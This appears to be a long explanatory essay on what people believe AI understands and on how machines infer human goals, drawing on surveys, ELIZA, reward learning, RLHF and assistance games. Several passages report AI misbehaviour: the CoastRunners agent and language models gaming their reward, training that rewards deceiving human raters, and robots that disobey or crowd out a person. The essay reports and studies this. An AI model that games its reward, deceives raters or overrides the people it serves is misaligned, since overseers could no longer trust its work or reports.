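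The study also asked participants how confident they were that they could get language models to do what they wanted. People who saw the tool video averaged 5.39 and those who saw the machine video 5.15, compared with 4.70 for people who saw no video. Chen and colleagues report no such rise for the companion video, although it praised the models' understanding most. This may be because the question is about the user's own skill, and the tool video had just given advice on wording requests. But the result suggests that people who attribute more of a mind to a machine don't necessarily expect better service from it.

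Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, with no evidence that its effect had changed in nine months. The videos seem to have had less effect on how people used a language model. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictitious AI system called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time in every group, with no significant difference between groups. However, the machine video did make people less likely to follow Theta when its answer contradicted itself.

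In these informational videos, a narrator made claims about real products, and viewers had no reason to think the claims were invented. The students in Budapest discounted *The Matrix* because they knew it was a film, so a story might have a weaker effect than a video presented as fact. But films might also have a stronger effect, because they last two hours, can make the audience care about their characters, and are seen in large numbers over a lifetime. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a single message immediately after people had seen it. Pintér found few experiments in the field and no studies that followed people over a long period, so there is little evidence about which of these differences matters more.

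None of these studies measured whether a story changed people's belief that a machine would grasp their goals. To test that, researchers could show one group an episode in which a ship's computer understands everything, another an episode in which a wish goes wrong, and a third something without machines. A few weeks later, they could describe a guest telling a house that she is cold while a baby sleeps next door, and ask what a real AI system would do. They should ask separately whether it would realize that the baby mattered and whether it would keep the noise down, because people might expect the first without the second. They would also need to check whether any difference between the groups lasted.

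### Using AI instead of watching it

Films had little competition in shaping what people expected of AI when few people had used anything they thought of as AI. News coverage gives some evidence of how this changed. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and, as Pintér reports, found that the connection between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. Pintér suspects that *Terminator 2*, released in 1991, was the reason. Yujia Zhai and colleagues studied almost 40 years of media coverage and also found that films mattered most in the 1990s. Coverage of AI products that anyone could use later took their place.

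The interviews in Budapest suggest the same thing. Before ChatGPT, several students said they had used only basic assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, and they often relied mainly on science fiction to picture AI's future. In the later interviews, many had used ChatGPT or similar systems. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. But Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, and there had been a lot of news about AI in between, so using these systems may not explain the whole change.

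Direct experience can correct expectations that come from films. In a study published in 2013, Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues looked at how people reacted to a real robot, the Interactive Urban Robot. Pintér reports that science fiction had raised people's expectations of real robots and fed their fears of being replaced or subjugated. When people met the robot, their expectations and fears came closer to matching what it could do.

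Chen and colleagues saw a hint of something similar with Theta. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities after using Theta's answers gave an average of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. The pattern was the same among people who had watched the tool video. But by design, half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves and half were wrong, so using them was unlikely to raise people's ratings. Across all groups, the task made no significant difference. Ratings of cognitive capacities also fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. They had also started screening participants by their use of language models instead of their knowledge of AI, which could account for some of the fall.

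Using AI doesn't always make people expect less of it. Some of the later students in Budapest thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films more believable, while others thought it showed how much the films exaggerate. A chatbot that answers a vague request well gives its user better reason to expect understanding than a fictional assistant like J.A.R.V.I.S. does, although one good answer doesn't show how the chatbot will handle the next request.

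If direct use is replacing fiction as a guide, stories should now matter most to people who don't use AI. In the Pew survey that Gottfried and colleagues report, 51% of American adults said they didn't use chatbots. These people have also heard about AI from the news, friends and advertisements, so researchers would have to separate the influence of films from that of those sources.

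## What do people believe AI systems understand about their wishes?

Many people believe that a computer does exactly what you tell it, but also that it understands what you mean. Chatbots have made the second belief common, though it conflicts with the first. Someone might type a rambling, misspelt question and expect a sensible answer. That same afternoon, when a friend wonders whether such systems might have aims of their own, the same person might say that they only do what they're told.

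### Obedient machines and ELIZA

The idea that computers only do what they are told is older than electronics. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything. Everyday experience seems to support her view. If you select the wrong column in a spreadsheet, for example, the program adds up that column.

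The idea is annoying because it means the machine won't correct for your slips, but reassuring because it means the machine will do only what you asked. Chatbots, however, cope with slips all the time, and Wiener's checkers program, which beat the people who wrote it, is evidence against the belief that machines do only what they're asked.

The belief that a machine understands you doesn't require a very capable machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, showed this in 1966 with a program called ELIZA. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who mostly hands patients' remarks back to them. It works roughly like this:

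1. The program scans the typed sentence for keywords, swaps words such as "my" and "your", and picks the keyword with the highest rank.
2. It compares the sentence with patterns attached to that keyword, which cut the sentence into pieces.
3. It puts one of the pieces into a ready-made reply.
4. If it finds no keyword, it returns to something the user typed earlier or prints a stock line such as "Please go on".

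In Weizenbaum's published example, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and the program repeats this back to her, though it has no information about boyfriends. If the guest in the cold room had typed "It's cold in here", the program would probably have replied "Please go on".

Weizenbaum reported that some users of his program ELIZA were hard to convince that they weren't dealing with a person. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could carry on alone. She may only have minded Weizenbaum reading what she typed, as people mind others reading their diaries, so the story doesn't establish that she believed the program understood her, although people often tell it to show this.

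Weizenbaum explained the effect with an example. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says, "Tell me about boats," you assume he has some reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Grice argued that people in conversation generally assume the other speaker is cooperating, and users assume this of a program too. They take it that the reply has a point, find one, and give the program credit for it. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because few other speakers can seem to know so little about the world and still appear to be cooperating.

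Later experiments found that people are also polite to computers. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, describe one by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper. Rao and colleagues note that this may be a social reflex, which people can have without believing that the computer has feelings.

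Some people believe AI systems are sentient, including people who know how the systems work. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. He lost his job over it, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024).

### Predicting a machine by giving it beliefs

Dennett's idea of the intentional stance helps to explain why people talk about machines this way even when they know better. His standard example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone playing against it could predict its next move from its circuits or its program. Instead, players assume that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, so they work out the best move and expect it to play that. This method works well against a good program, whatever is going on inside it.

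Philosophers disagree about what this method's success proves. Dennett thought that having beliefs is more or less a matter of being reliably predictable in this way. Jerry Fodor thought the method works on people because beliefs and desires really exist, as separate structures in the brain. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) sets out the corresponding argument for chatbots before turning to complications. You can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with suitable beliefs, goals and intentions, and on Fodor's reasoning, that is some evidence that it has them.

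A more practical problem for users is that the method needs a goal to start from. The goal is obvious in chess, but users have to guess a chatbot's goal, and the natural guess is that it is to help them. If its real objective is to earn high ratings, that guess will still give the right prediction most of the time, because helpful answers usually earn high ratings. It will fail when the answer that pleases someone doesn't help her. Similarly, a guest who assumed that the heating system's goal was to warm the room would have predicted a warm room, even though the system only changed the number on the wall display.

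People may start to see intentions in things very early in life. Leahy and Siu cite research which found that infants attribute intentions to human beings and also to things that solve problems flexibly, respond to social cues, and adjust when conditions change. Of these three behaviours, ELIZA could manage only the response to social cues, and only crudely. A current chatbot can seem to do all three within a few replies.

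### Conscious, intending, or understanding

Surveys have asked about several beliefs that are easy to confuse: that a chatbot is conscious, meaning that it has experiences; that it has intentions of its own; and that it is good at goal inference, meaning that it understands the user's intentions. A person can hold any one of these without the others. For example, a user may find that a chatbot nearly always works out what she wants and still think it has no inner life. Another may suspect that it has an agenda but find it very bad at following simple requests.

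The best-known figure is about consciousness and comes from a 2023 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, published in 2024. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so.

The two-thirds who attributed "some degree" of consciousness to ChatGPT include everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale from 1, for clearly no conscious experiences, to 100. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 other Americans in the summer of 2024. In that survey 43% chose 1, up from 33% in the earlier one, and the median answer was 6. Most people in both surveys declined to rule out that ChatGPT is conscious, but that is much weaker than believing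 it is.

The link with frequent use is also less clear than it first appeared. Participants in the later study answered separate questions about their use of chatbots, digital assistants such as Siri, and social AI such as Replika, a companionship app. Only the use of social AI was associated with higher ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness. Perhaps the heavy ChatGPT users in the first survey also used companion apps more, or perhaps people who readily see minds in machines are more likely to download such apps.

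People may rate a chatbot as highly conscious without feeling that it understood them. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's apparent knowledge mattered less to whether it seemed conscious in conversation than its expressing emotion and reflecting on its own thinking. A chatbot could do both at length and still get the user's request wrong.

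Only one of the polls asked about intentions directly. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that in September 2025, 37% of respondents said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it probably or definitely doesn't, and 16% weren't sure. Verasight surveyed 1,519 American adults, but only 353 answered this question, and the margin of error is 6.8 points, so the gap between 37% and 47% could be due to chance.

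The question also leaves "intentions" undefined. A respondent might say yes because she thinks the assistant intends to answer her question, or because she thinks it intends to keep her talking. Someone who says no may still treat it as having intentions when she uses it. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review that found users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them. They did this most when the system produced language and responded to what they said. A poll may therefore record what people would defend on reflection, but not what they assume when they type a request.

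### Databases, scripts and guesses

People's ideas about how a chatbot produces an answer give some indirect evidence. Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses published data from a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. When asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

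In the same survey, a third of respondents thought that AI systems learn to write from programmers' rules, and 39% knew that the systems learn by processing huge amounts of text.

Two-thirds of these people picture a machine that fetches something already written. That fits the obedient computer fairly well, and the 21% who chose a script would have been roughly right about ELIZA. Mishra's blog treats the database answer as a serious error, because people who think a chatbot retrieves checked facts may trust it too much. That worry seems reasonable, though some of the 45% may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web, as many could by 2025.

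But people's beliefs about where a machine's answers come from don't show whether they think it understands questions. Someone who thinks it looks answers up may also think it first works out what the user wants, as a good librarian does. Among people who correctly say that it predicts words, one may think that such a system can't understand anything, while another thinks that it has to understand the request to predict well. The survey had no question about understanding, so its results don't distinguish between these views.

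### A joke about fried chicken

Rao and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people think an AI has understood somebody. They had 59 native Mandarin speakers, with an average age of 23, read short exchanges in Chinese. In one, a person says she ate fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" Both groups read the same words, but the researchers told 30 participants that another person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had.

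Afterwards, participants went through the exchanges again. When they judged that a reply didn't fit the statement before it, they said whether the reason was irony, politeness, a misunderstanding of the statement, or something else. Each participant had seen 40 ironic replies.

| How participants explained the reply | Written by a person | Written by an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irony | 842 | 634 |
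| Misunderstanding | 177 | 455 |
| Politeness | 102 | 40 |

Participants who thought a human had written the ironic replies attributed about 15% of them to misunderstanding, compared with about 39% among those who thought an AI had written the same replies. Irony was still the most common explanation for the AI's replies. Rao and colleagues call this pattern a partial intentional stance. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain were consistent with the participants' answers, as ironic replies produced a smaller extra response when participants thought an AI had written them.

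Weizenbaum's users interpreted a program's replies charitably, but many of Rao and colleagues' participants did not. This may be because ELIZA's users were talking about themselves, while Rao and colleagues' participants read other people's conversations. Perhaps it also matters that a therapist's vague question is easy to excuse, whereas praise for a day of fried chicken is either a joke or a mistake, and people may know from experience that chatbots make mistakes. The sample was small and young, and the researchers presented the AI as a system built in their own laboratory, so users of a familiar product might be more or less charitable.

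### How often people choose the genie

Another way to find out what people believe is to ask them for a comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and say why. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, from samples that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Software grouped the answers by similarity, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors. These are some of them:

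| AI is like | Share of answers | Change over the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool, such as a calculator or an engine | 10% | No clear trend |
| A brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | No clear trend |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |
| A god | 1% | Rose |
| A figure from folklore, such as a fairy godmother | 1% | No clear trend |

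Genies and similar figures account for 498 answers. Together with gods and folklore figures such as ghosts and the devil, they make up about 6% of answers. The public seldom mentions genies, though AI safety researchers often do.

Most people who chose it didn't mean what Wiener meant, either. Cheng and colleagues found that they focused on abilities that seem magical in scope. One participant said that a genie can create both good and bad things, but another chose a fortune-teller, who answers questions but doesn't grant wishes. The fairy godmother was there "to help you with whatever you need", which is the opposite of the monkey's paw. So the 4% is not the share of people who worry about literal obedience.

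Worries about understanding appear under other headings. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time and has a lot to say, but doesn't understand the context. Another called it a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding. The most common comparison was to a tool, which often reflects the old idea of the obedient machine. One person wrote that a calculator needs the right input to give an accurate output.

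Over the period, people's metaphors for AI became more human. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate whether each metaphor treated AI as a person, and the share that did so rose by 34%. Measured warmth rose by 41%, and measured competence fell by 8%. You would expect a friend or an assistant to know what you mean, so this could be a sign that the second idea is gaining on the first. The evidence is indirect, because software scored the metaphors and nobody asked the participants what the friend or assistant in their metaphor would understand.

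### Taking advice

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about an AI's mind change what they do with it, and registered their main analyses in advance. Each of the 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they took to be ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. When the advice differed from their own answer, participants switched to it 58% of the time.

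Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities. Ratings for intelligence, which included capacities such as reasoning, planning, memory and communication, averaged 59 out of 100. Ratings for experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who rated it higher on experience took its advice slightly less often, perhaps because they thought a system with emotions would be less reliable about facts. There was strong statistical evidence that participants who rated it as more conscious did not take its advice more often.

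People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but their choices in the task showed no sign of greater trust. This is a reason for caution about any survey that only asks people how much they trust AI.

These are correlations from a narrow task. A question about the population of Colombia only requires an adviser who knows the answer, so it makes sense to go by intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that emotion might count for more in advice about relationships or mental health. The adviser's objective might matter too. Someone choosing a phone contract needs an assistant that knows about contracts, understands what she needs, and is trying to save *her* money. None of the 20 capacities was about understanding what the user wants or being on her side, so the study can't show whether people check for either before they take advice.

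### Toddlers and executives

Designers influence these expectations when they describe a product. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 260 people planned a holiday from Montreal with the help of what they believed was an AI. They first read a short description that compared the AI to, for example, a toddler or a shrewd executive. A person typed all the replies without knowing which description the participant had read.

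According to one psychological theory, people see what they expect to see, so a flattering description of an AI should improve their opinion of it. According to another, people judge an experience against their expectations, so the same description should lower their opinion. The results for competence fit the second theory. Participants who had read a description that suggested low competence found the AI more usable and were more willing to cooperate with it and use it again. The results for warmth fit the first theory, as people who expected a warm assistant liked it better. In a separate study, people choosing which system to try preferred those that sounded more competent, so promising competence attracts customers but later disappoints them.

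Participants who expected an expert were let down even though a human was interpreting their requests. An assistant like J.A.R.V.I.S. sets an even higher standard. However, the study is from 2020, when people were used to clumsy booking bots, and the same descriptions might have a different effect on someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

Expectations also affect what people bother to say. Leahy and Siu's argument about half-stated goals applies well beyond the example of the sleeping baby. The things they say people normally expect of one another include moving efficiently towards a goal, looking at the object one is about to handle, and hurrying only when something is urgent. Nobody includes these in a request. A robot that searches a building by calculating where an object is most likely to be may take a roundabout route, and its owner may conclude that it is lost. Leahy and Siu recommend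 that designers compare each expectation with each part of the robot, then warn users which ones it will break and why. They haven't tested this in practice.

Such a warning has to overcome the impression the machine makes. If an assistant chats fluently and picks up hints, its owner will probably assume that it also noticed the baby, and she won't mention the baby any more than she would to a friend. She might be more careful with a machine introduced as a toddler, because people are used to spelling things out for toddlers. Khadpe and colleagues measured how much people liked the AI and wanted to use it, so we can only guess whether people would also give clearer instructions to an AI that was described more humbly.

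## How does a real machine work out what a person wants?

If nobody mentions the sleeping baby, a machine has to learn about her some other way. It can't read thoughts, so it has only what people say and do and what its designers built in. In the crudest approach, the designer decides in advance what people will want and writes it down as a score, so the machine doesn't have to infer it.

### A score written by hand

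In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. The designer has to choose the reward, and the best-known example of a bad choice is the boat race that Gabriel cited. The original account is *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei.

People who play CoastRunners understand that they should finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximize the score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire,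 crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The score was the agent's only evidence of what its designers wanted, so the agent was more like the apprentice's broom than the teenager with the headphones. DeepMind (2020) used the case to explain a general risk of rewarding steps along the way. Designers often do this because a program learns slowly if it gets no reward until the end, but the added rewards can change which strategy is best. Designers can add them safely by tying the points to the boat's position, so that it gains points by moving forward and loses the same number by moving back. A full circle would then earn nothing, whereas each circle in CoastRunners earned more points.

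The agent in this race, ten years ago, had no language and had never seen a person race, but language models have since also found ways to score well without doing the task. Clark and Amodei saw the race as an example of the specification problem, which leaves designers with "imperfect but easily measured proxies". They suggested having the agent copy human players, having people rate its performance, or training it on many similar games until it learned the common sense that the goal of a race is to finish. They saw a risk in the last approach, because an agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road hardly matters, then apply that lesson where leaving the road matters a great deal.

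### From words to a goal

All of these suggestions replace the designer's guess with evidence about what people want. Bayes' rule describes how to weigh such evidence:

P(goal given words) is proportional to P(words given goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the person spoke. P(words given goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to choose those words. Multiplying the two for each possible goal, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each goal after the person has spoken.

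Suppose someone tells a household robot to "clear the table" when the table holds dirty dishes and an unfinished jigsaw. She might want only the dishes gone, or everything.

| | Dishes only | Everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before she speaks | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability that she would use these words | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The two multiplied | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Probability after she speaks | 0.56 | 0.44 |

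Her words raise the probability that she wants everything cleared, because someone who only wanted the dishes gone might well have said "clear the dishes". Grice's hearer reasons in much the same way when he considers what else a speaker could have said. But she could still mean only the dishes, and choosing the likelier goal would ignore how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose we rate the harm of breaking up a jigsaw she wanted to keep at 20, leaving one she wanted cleared at 4, and interrupting her with a question at 1.

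| The robot's choice | Cost if she meant dishes only | Cost if she meant everything | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear everything | 20 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Clear the dishes | 0 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Ask her | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So the robot should ask. If she were on the phone and interrupting her carried a penalty of 3, it should clear the dishes and leave the jigsaw without asking. If she had said "clear the dishes", the robot would have so little doubt that asking would waste her time.

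If the robot had the same beliefs but its objective counted only the area of bare table, it would clear everything, because moving the jigsaw exposes more wood. It would still put the probability that she wanted the jigsaw left alone at 0.56, but that number wouldn't affect its decision. It wouldn't ask her, because no answer would change its score. Making the robot better at understanding her wouldn't help, because it would break up the jigsaw even if it were 99% sure she wanted to keep it.

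### Learning from what people do

People also show what they want through their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning observes someone over time and infers what reward she seems to be maximizing. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. The inference requires an assumption about how people act on their goals. The simplest is that they always choose the best action. A common alternative is that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, with a setting for how often they make mistakes.

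*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward and adopt it as its own. The first is that a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning would end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of getting her what she wants. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person simply gets on with the task, but someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where she keeps the spare beans, and let it practise and make mistakes.

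Orders are behaviour too, so a robot can treat them as evidence of what a person wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses each order to estimate the person's preferences, then acts on that estimate. They proved that if the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her preferences, the second robot can do better, provided its model of her is right. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. Their example is a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

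### Learning from what people prefer

People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to demonstrate a good answer to every question. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is the foundational work on training machines from such comparisons. It estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours of human labour, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

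The method assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that a rater comparing answers A and B chooses according to the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the rater is as likely to choose one as the other. If A is ahead by 1, the rater chooses A about 73% of the time, and if A is ahead by 3, about 95% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training on human feedback then goes roughly like this:

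1. People compare pairs of answers and record which they prefer.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.
3. The system that produces answers trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model.

The scores estimate what raters choose, which isn't always what they would want if they knew more. Suppose the raters compare photographs of tables that two robots have cleared. One table is bare and the other still has a jigsaw on it. The raters haven't been told whose jigsaw it was, and the bare table looks like a better job, so they choose it three times out of four. By the formula, the reward model should put the bare table ahead by about 1.1 points, and a robot trained on those scores will learn to remove jigsaws. The raters chose honestly and nobody wrote a bad formula for tidiness, but the raters'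 approval has become a proxy, much as the points in CoastRunners were.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful answers, which rewards a system for deceiving them. Herbie's lies in "Liar!" were similar, although training can produce such deception without telepathy or the First Law. The paper also notes that raters usually judge a single reply. A question looks less helpful than a finished answer, so the training discourages systems from asking, even when a question would lead to a better result two turns later.

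*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds that a bare choice between two options is ambiguous. A rater may prefer one video of a robot to another because of the robot's speed, its care or where it put a cup down, and the recorded choice is the same in each case.

### A machine that knows it doesn't know

Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others proposed building the uncertainty into the machine's objective. Their paper describes a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a set of numbers, θ, that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching what she does. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

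The robot receives the same reward as the human, so it gains nothing by misleading her about how well things are going. The shared reward also gives the robot a reason to find out what she wants and gives her a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching with office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

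Suppose each staple is worth 0.51 to her and each paperclip 0.49. If she were working alone, she should make two staples. But a robot that assumes she is working alone would learn only that she prefers staples, not how strongly. It would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the robot expects to be taught, she does better to make one of each. This is worth 0.02 less to her than two staples, but it lets the robot conclude that she hardly minds which she gets. The robot can conclude this only because someone with a strong preference would have made two of the same kind. In assistance games, what the robot should learn from an action depends on everything the person might have done under other goals, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of these games.

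For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of this problem, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger version in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. An assistant trained with a standard learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks that an uninformed assistant places are wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success when they trained the assistant to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then used those predictions to search ahead. Working with a simulated person, this assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from about 245 to 179.

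Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player knocked out one block, it removed the other extra blocks. The researchers had earlier tried rewarding an assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They noted that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

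They also sketch how to train a language model this way. One model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that merely fooled the simulated person would get a low score. That would remove one proxy, but the judge's verdict would be another, and a judge can make mistakes too.

Assistance games define the robot's reward as the human's, which addresses the gap between inferring a goal and adopting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that misalignment comes entirely from the machine's lack of information, because designers who could describe the right reward could program it in. That is true within the game, but a designer who trains a real system on approval hasn't given it the user's reward, however much the system learns about the user.

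### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they rely on a model of how people behave, and the model is always partly wrong. Suppose the guest in the cold room wants it to be 21 degrees but turns the dial up to 24 because she believes, as many people do, that a higher setting warms the room faster. A system that assumes she knows how heating works will infer that she wants 24. Her behaviour fits either explanation, so more nights of it would only make the system more confident of its mistake.

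Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much such errors matter. They proved that a model of a person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a badly wrong estimate of what she wants. To prove it, they imagined a person who departs from the model at precisely the actions the machine happens to observe, which they think is unlikely in practice. But they also proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected error about what she wants can't exceed a fixed multiple of the average error in the model of her behaviour, so halving the model's error would halve the limit on the expected error. In their experiments, which included data from people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors about the reward.

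Much depends on the assumptions here. One is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes someone less likely to choose it. For example, a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where this plausible assumption fails.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward best fits the data, when usually many do, and that they measure error in a misleading way. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 are close, for example, but a machine that got the sign wrong would prefer exactly what the person wanted to avoid. Skalse and Abate use a measure that accounts for how rewards rank different courses of action, and conclude that very mild errors in the model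 can lead to very large errors about what someone wants. Their argument seems to be a better reason to distrust any guarantee than to expect ordinary mistakes to be disastrous.

Two research teams have found partial remedies. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve assistance games that also works without assuming the human is rational. Laidlaw and colleagues based their simulated builder partly on recordings of five real people, because simulated builders that played as well as possible poorly predicted what real players did.

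Milli and colleagues suggested making the robot err towards obedience, because a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about will disobey more than it should. If the table-clearing robot's model doesn't include the value people place on half-finished jigsaws, the order "leave that corner alone" will match none of the preferences it considers possible, and it will treat the order as a mistake. Adding features that turn out not to matter makes a robot more obedient, so including too many features is safer than including too few. They also propose using the robot's first order to check for missing features. With the right method of estimation, the robot should almost always agree with that order. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey the order.

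*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also points out that assistance games replace the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior, which is the list of possible goals and their starting probabilities. A goal that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the machine observes, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Even so, it should be easier to write a list that includes the right goal than to pick that goal in advance.

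### When it pays to ask

Asking a question lets a machine correct a wrong guess before the guess does any harm. The idea of choosing between asking and acting by expected loss is old, and *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits a version for spoken dialogue to Paek and Horvitz in 2000. People seem to do something similar. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the bar had four drinks, participants could list them all without needing to know what the customer liked. When it had eight, they asked more often if they didn't know the customer's tastes.

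In a second experiment, 120 people read orders such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", set in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask which cabinet when there were two than when there was one. A third cabinet made no difference. Making a mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4 points. In this experiment, the presence of any doubt affected people's ratings far more than the stakes did.

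Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the choice by expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose, on average, by acting now instead of with full information. For the robot at the table, that is the 1.7 it expects to lose by clearing only the dishes. A question that settles the matter is worth asking if the loss from asking is smaller than that.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into assistants that run on language models. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better it could act after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks a question only if doing so still comes out better than acting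 immediately.

This differs from asking the question that would reduce uncertainty most. The answer to "Whose jigsaw is it?" might give the robot a lot of information without changing what it should do. REVOIR also allows for corrections. If the woman can add "and the jigsaw, please", the penalty for wrongly leaving it might be 1 instead of 4. The expected penalty for clearing the dishes then falls to 0.44, and the robot should start work without asking.

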